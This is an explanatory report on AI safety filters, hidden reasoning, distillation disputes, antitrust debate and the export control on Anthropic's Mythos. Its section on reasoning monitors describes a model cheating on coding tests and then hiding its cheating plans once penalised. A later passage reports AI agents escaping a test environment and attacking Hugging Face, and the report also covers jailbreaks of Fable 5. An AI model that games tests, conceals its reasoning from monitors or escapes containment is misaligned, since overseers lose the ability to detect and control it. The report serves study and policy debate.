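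Either kind of filter can create a false sense of security. A small company might install gpt-oss-safeguard, write a vague policy and assume its chatbot is safe. It could at least test the filter on its own conversations first. John Thickstun, a computer scientist quoted by Nolan, worries instead that widespread use of OpenAI's tools would spread OpenAI's idea of safety. Letting users write their own policies reduces this risk, but OpenAI's training still shapes how the model interprets them.

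Anthropic briefly took secrecy further by hiding when one of its safeguards was active. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with certain requests, with no notice to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It conceded that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off. Users could not tell whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened, and a slightly more precise filter does not justify that.

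### The commercial value of a good filter

A filter that adds no capability can still be worth a lot of money, because it can determine whether a company can safely sell a capable model at all. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Two months later, a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests redirected to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, so customers got more use out of the same Fable 5 model.

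Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a further step, selling one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Cybersecurity filters interrupt Fable 5.1 users about 60 per cent less often than before, partly because Anthropic now lets those users search for software flaws. An improved filter helped end the US export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, though Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this filter flagged more harmless coding requests.

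A competitor with a similarly capable model but a cruder filter would have to release later, block more customers or accept more risk. Anthropic would lose some of its advantage over such a competitor if it gave away its trained filters and data. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the secrecy is due to this advantage and how much to security. The advantage also gives companies a reason to pay for filters themselves, a reason they lack for many other safety tools that add no capability.

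The same competition can encourage a company to publish. Anthropic had attracted business customers partly through its reputation for strong safeguards, and a July 2025 estimate put its share of business use of language models at 32 per cent, compared with OpenAI's 25 per cent. Nolan reports suspicions that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to weaken that advantage. If so, OpenAI had less to lose than Anthropic by making customisable filters free, though it still kept its best filter private.

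## Hidden reasoning and safety information shared among American developers

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. People can search this text for signs that the model is cheating or misleading them, but a competitor can also use it as training data. The leading American developers hide most of this text from the public. They share some other safety information with one another, and in 2026 several of them said antitrust law should let them share more.

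### What written reasoning reveals

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating. A model in training had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without fixing the program. A second model, used as a monitor, caught about 60 per cent of the cheating when given only the first model's actions, and about 95 per cent when also given its reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. A developer that wants to keep this warning sign therefore has to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

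A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. In another 2025 study, Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore weak evidence that a model is behaving well, though a written plan to cheat is still strong evidence of misbehaviour.

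DeepSeek's report on R1 shows why competitors want the reasoning text. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths competition after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The same base model scored 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers and reasoning written by R1. A Stanford-led group used just 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model to raise a similar Qwen model's AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or seven more problems out of 30.

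### Why OpenAI hid it

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it would show users a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the original hidden. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it would not train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

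The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI left the reasoning untrained, and the policy argument explains why it didn't show the text to every customer. Neither is a reason to keep the text from independent researchers, and OpenAI has since let some of them read it, including METR, which got access to GPT-5's reasoning for a safety evaluation in 2025. Commercial advantage is probably a large part of why OpenAI withholds it from everyone else.

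Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, partly to help alignment researchers. Three months later, with Claude 4, it switched to summaries for longer reasoning, though customers who needed the original could ask its sales team for it. Google also moved to summaries that spring, and they have remained the usual practice for closed models.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its output, including its reasoning, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that also lets others train on its outputs. Outside researchers can therefore study raw reasoning more easily on Chinese models than on the American models that more of their readers use.

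A newer technique called "recurrent depth" could make it less important who sees a model's reasoning text. According to Mint, a model using it processes a question repeatedly before generating an answer, which can make the model harder to monitor. If the reasoning never becomes text, a competitor can't copy it, but a safety team can't read it either and would have to rely on interpretability tools.

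### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique when a company distils its own model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen models. The dispute is about companies that distil another company's model against its owner's terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Google reported a separate campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

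The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the damage. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of them, but that was 150 times as many examples as the Stanford-led group used. Such campaigns are also hard to spot, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

The three companies did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Anthropic's claims. Answering an earlier accusation in 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some answers from OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security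 Collaboration*.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models' lead over foreign ones has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. Nobody has shown how much distillation contributed. Chinese developers have also benefited from published methods and made advances of their own, such as GRPO.

The main safety problem is that a distilled model may acquire an ability without the safeguards. The original developer's filters stay on its own servers, and as Just Security notes, refusals learned in training do not reliably carry over. If the new model has open weights, users can cheaply train away any refusals it has. Hiding the reasoning may slow distillation, but DeepSeek's alleged request to Claude suggests that a determined competitor can get a substitute for it.

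Distillation also affects who pays for research. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act arguing that staying ahead is very expensive for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would have to publish the standards. Publication would help small developers, but detailed detection instructions would also help people trying to avoid detection.

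### What the Frontier Model Forum can share

Each company sees only part of a distillation campaign. If every developer investigated a network once it had opened 50 suspicious accounts, a distiller could open 40 with each of three developers and avoid investigation, despite having 120 in total. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and scrambled versions of prompts that they can compare without reading. Sharing this information would not make a recipient's model more capable.

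The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for American developers to share safety information. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has organised several such exchanges. But Meserole testified that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

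An article in Just Security argues that this law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more. Company lawyers need time to study each proposal, so a researcher who finds a flaw can't simply call a counterpart at another company. The article's writers, who helped develop the legislation they recommend, acknowledge that rivalry between the companies also plays a part.

### Google DeepMind's limits on publication

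Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from publishing its own research. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former research scientists and reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder by introducing a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad beside others.

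A six-month delay is modest by academic standards, but it is about as long as American developers' current lead by Meserole's estimate. A method may therefore lose much of its commercial value by the time DeepMind releases it. It may keep most of its safety value, unless other developers have released dangerous models in the meantime.

Blocking unflattering results is harder to defend. One former employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind has also kept releasing some safety tools, including Gemma Scope 2, which came out eight months after the report. The limits seem selective, so it is hard for outsiders to know what has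 been withheld.

### Safety talks among three competitors

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared the work to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

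Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate safety discussions among the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

The public replies led four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down and would therefore give subscribers less for their money (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The coordination began in July, they say, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

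The suit is about pace, not the exchange of safety methods, but it might reasonably make a company lawyer more nervous about both. As of early December, there was little public evidence of what the three-company talks had produced.

### The agreement to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models once before, in the summer of 2025, and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company had a reason to look for faults that the other might have missed or preferred not to publicise.

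In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a contract that would have required each to let the other stress-test its models over a network. The proposal did not cover unreleased models, according to the Chinese news item *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from 华尔街见闻.

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model. The proposed agreement would not have let Anthropic test that model, which is a serious gap. Testers with ordinary network access would also see only summaries of a model's reasoning, unless the companies made an exception.

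Reports disagree about what happened to the deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* broke the story on 21 September. SBS's Korean account, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, places the negotiations earlier in the year and cites a source who didn't know whether the companies had finished before the July incident. Both companies declined to comment. Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as still under way, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had quietly abandoned the deal. The Korean account is the most careful of these, and it does not establish whether the talks were still going in September or had collapsed. Neither company has announced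 a signed agreement.

Amodei and Altman have since favoured a different arrangement, in which independent evaluators such as METR work inside each company and have similar access to employees, including to unreleased models. Elon Musk prefers something closer to peer review, in which competing laboratories test one another's models before release.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Members of both parties introduced it in the House too. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two activities from antitrust law:

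1. Companies could exchange information or help, including software, data and staff, to deal with certain AI security risks.
2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

The risks include biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in ways that could cause these harms. They also include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs. Companies might therefore have to show that the Chinese government controls or directs a privately owned Chinese developer, or that the developer's copying creates one of the other risks.

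A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and that any purpose other than security was insubstantial. Recipients must use what they receive for security and have reasonable controls against other uses. These conditions suit some safety tools much better than others.

| What companies might share | Capability the recipient gains | Likely position under the bill |
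|---|---|---|
| Signs of a foreign distillation campaign | Little or none | Exempt, if the bill covers the organisation behind it |
| A way past biological safeguards, and the repair | Little or none | Exempt |
| A training method that reduces dangerous answers and improves coding | Possibly a lot | Doubtful |
| An agreement to delay a dangerous model | None | Exempt after written notice |

The third row describes the type of tool that companies are already most reluctant to share. A recipient can't easily use the method to make a model safer without also making it better at coding. The bill would therefore help mostly with tools that add little capability. It would not pay an owner for giving up a valuable method or require anyone to share.

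The first part of the exemption is fairly narrow. The second is broader than supporters often suggest, since it could cover an agreement to stop training a whole generation of models. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentions only delays to deployment, although the bill also covers development and training. The companies would have to give notice but would not need approval, and the public would have no right to see the notice. The bill's explicit ban on using the exemption for price-fixing or dividing up markets applies only to the first part. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

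The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). Its sponsors also tried to put the exemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A source told Bloomberg in mid-September that this had happened. Two days later, Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

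At the beginning of December, the exemption had not become law by either route, and it was still uncertain whether the defence bill would keep it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that leaders expected to release the final bill within days and had approved three measures on chip exports to China. If the bill leaves out the exemption, its sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when a new Congress takes over and unfinished bills lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats will then control both chambers, and that Representative George Whitesides, one of the sponsors, will help lead a new House group on AI safety.

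### Whether the companies need an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The fear is that the largest companies will keep smaller competitors out by writing rules they themselves can afford and then agreeing how to apply them. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies share this concern. Senator Josh Hawley rejected any exemption and proposed making companies liable for harm caused by recklessly designed agents. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

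A 1978 US Supreme Court decision gives critics some support. The case concerned a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. Their professional society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. The decision still makes it hard to defend an agreement simply by saying that it improves safety.

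Some critics think safety cooperation has already gone too far. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its flaw-finding model Mythos. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that ProMarket, an antitrust publication, argued the project could be an illegal restraint of trade, because members share sensitive information and get a powerful model that outsiders can't use. ProMarket added that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting access. Just Security answers this kind of criticism by arguing that a wider release would have made both misuse and distillation more likely. Both sides have a point, but the competitive harm depends heavily on who may join and how long outsiders have to wait.

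Many antitrust specialists think the companies can share safety information without a new law. An analysis published by Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow.

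In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies set a precedent by announcing that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that the administration was considering whether to update that guidance for AI. He also offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern, but none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

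Supporters of the bill reply that guidance would be useful but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The subscribers' lawsuit shows that this concern is real. Individual rulings from the agencies often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered flaw. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have not replaced them. Even after the 2014 statement, Congress found it necessary to pass a law in 2015 protecting exchanges of cybersecurity information.

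Treating the bill's two halves, sharing safety information and agreeing to delay models, separately would resolve much of the disagreement. Sharing a jailbreak or the signs of a distillation campaign resembles the cybersecurity exchanges that the government has encouraged since 2014, and it does little to restrict competition. A short law or clear guidance could protect this sharing with little downside. An agreement to delay models is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and it might be reasonable to require companies to get approval from a public body first.

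It's unclear how much the law holds the companies back. Lehane's comments suggest that OpenAI felt able to talk without a waiver, but Meserole described members avoiding a whole subject. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, made perhaps the best practical argument for it, which is that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk.

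### Who is left outside

SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does any start-up or smaller developer. The bill would protect exchanges with these companies too, but a small company would still have to persuade a larger one to share, as would universities and makers of open-weight models. Developers in China are even less likely to receive such information, because the bill treats China as one of the threats.

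Sharing safety techniques only within the club could leave much of the risk in place if accidents are most likely outside it. Suppose six members each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, four outsiders each have a 10 per cent chance, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 42 per cent. If the members share a technique that halves their risk, the total falls only to about 38 per cent. If the outsiders get it too, and it works as well for them, the total falls to about 23 per cent.

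Real members of the Forum may have more powerful models, so an accident at one of them could be worse. Giving outsiders the technique could also make them more capable or intensify the race. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a fix for a known flaw, or a warning that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. The Forum could share such fixes and warnings with any developer once its members have protected themselves, much as its proposals for biology tests allow wider disclosure after a fix.

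*China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the proposed cooperation a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper has an obvious interest in criticizing the plan, and Amodei's essay did aim to slow China's progress. But Chinese developers release many of the world's most capable open-weight models, which anyone can run without a filter, and a warning shared only within an American forum does nothing to make those models safer.

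## Claude Mythos: a tool for finding software flaws under export control

Unlike a safeguard filter, a model that finds security flaws in software gives its owner a new way to harm people as well as protect them. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so the protective ability and the dangerous ability are the same. This is the extreme case of entanglement, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-known example. Mythos is also a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at security to its skill at programming and reasoning, so giving someone Mythos to find flaws would also give them one of the most capable models in the world.

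Anthropic keeps the weights private and lets vetted organisations run the model over a network. In June 2026, the US government put the newest version under export control, and no customer could use it for two weeks.

### Whom Anthropic admitted, and on what terms

Anthropic announced the model Mythos Preview and its access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic included Google, which sells competing AI models, so it evidently worried less about helping a rival than about flaws in software that almost everyone uses.

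Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Partners would share lessons with each other where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

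One of the early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have fixed both.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the new members.

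Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

### Repairs for everyone, scans for members

In a May update, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. The benefit to outsiders depended on whose code had the flaws.

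Although Mythos is a club good, the patches it leads to are public goods that can help everybody, including people in countries that cannot use it. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use, and anyone can install the repaired version. Firefox users benefit in much the same way. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

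Scans of an organisation's own code help outsiders much less. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, which made its customers safer. But a hospital outside the programme that had written its own booking software could not use Cloudflare's results to repair it and needed the tool itself.

Restricted access could also keep outsiders from learning about flaws in systems they relied on. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found such flaws in systems used by European banks. At the time, no European institution could see the findings. Anthropic has since let partners share what they find with regulators, maintainers and other outsiders, according to Techzine.

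Even the public benefit has been slow, because finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
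| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about 3. At that repair rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The actual backlog may be somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

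Many more flaws still have to be checked or reported. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers. It reported another 3,225 without this outside review.

Delay is risky because other people can find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's records and found that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers are finding these flaws independently, attackers may be finding them too.

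One partner's Mythos scan does not spoil another's, but a maintainer who is handling one report has less time for others. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Usage credits pay for more searching, while many of the repairs depend on volunteers. Anthropic's original offer contained 25 times as much in credits as in cash. In August 2026, it added $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, partly to patch known flaws and automate more of the work.

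To make its claims checkable without helping attackers, Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw, a short string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Working backwards from the hash to the flaw is impractical, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they match. The usual rule is to publish the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update.

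### Eighteen days in June

The export control came and went quickly:

1. **9 June.** Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.
2. **12 June.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic shut both down for everyone that night.
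3. **26 June.** Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed blocked.
4. **30 June.** The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

Lutnick's letter covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities immediately, so the order also cut off every American customer.

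The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. The government knew who the trusted partners were, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. The new permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to a new model and its safeguards when the model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. It will also tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the repairs, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and contribute evaluations to a voluntary industry standard. The government thus gained access to some of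 Anthropic's private safety tools without Anthropic having to publish them.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but an official gave several reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another company had claimed that it could jailbreak the model, and the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

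The other company was Amazon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

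Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak had not given access to any unusual capability. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a product over such a narrow failure, new releases would halt across the industry.

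Anthropic made these comparisons itself, but they are strong evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They do not show that the safeguards would have held against a better jailbreak. Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities.

The official wanted time to strengthen government systems, which is a better argument because it does not depend on how serious Amazon's discovery was. But the shutdown also took the model away from many people who were strengthening other systems. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but complained that this decision had no transparent legal process or clear technical basis.

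Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could learn the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure.

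### Whether access over a network is an export

Export law usually deals with things that cross a border. When someone in Paris uses a model like Mythos, the weights typically stay on a server in the United States and only text crosses the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as exporting access to a capability without transferring possession of the technology.

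The law firm Mayer Brown analysed the government's case in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

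Mayer Brown called the use of these powers unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries is also an odd basis for excluding civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant.

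The government has some arguments for its position. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the model's offensive abilities supports the claim that foreign intelligence services might misuse it. Export law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States. If a model's answers count as such knowledge, giving a foreigner access to the model might count as a deemed export. But a foreign engineer who asks Mythos to check a program learns about that program and very little about how to build Mythos.

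A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, which ended the restriction but left that question unsettled, so it could try the same approach with another model.

The law may also create a bad incentive to publish model weights. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. A developer that limits access to its model can therefore face a control that a less careful developer escapes.

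### Defenders abroad

Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the order mostly took access away from Americans and their allies. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. By 15 June, more than 60 American security experts had signed an open letter against the control, according to The Stack. The letter later had more than 100 signatories, including experts from allied countries.

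A foreign defender could wait months for access. Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, but the agency began testing Mythos 5 only about three months later. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay partly to the export control and partly to long negotiations over what ENISA could do with the model. By then, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly did not have Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first foreign organisations to test the original Mythos.

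OpenAI partly filled the gap. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got Mythos 5. This was useful to ENISA, but the European agency still depended on an American company and on the US government's next decisions.

Allied politicians quickly drew that conclusion. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not think anyone had done anything wrong, but warned that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called for European models with open weights. The export control was meant to protect an American advantage, but it gave customers a reason to buy from foreign competitors. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said American companies were also arranging backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models.

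The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between American and European security specialists survived the dispute. It recommends a permanent forum where the United States and Europe could settle disagreements about access before one side cuts the other off. The European Commission and ENISA are planning rules for access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, and expect both to be ready by the end of 2026.

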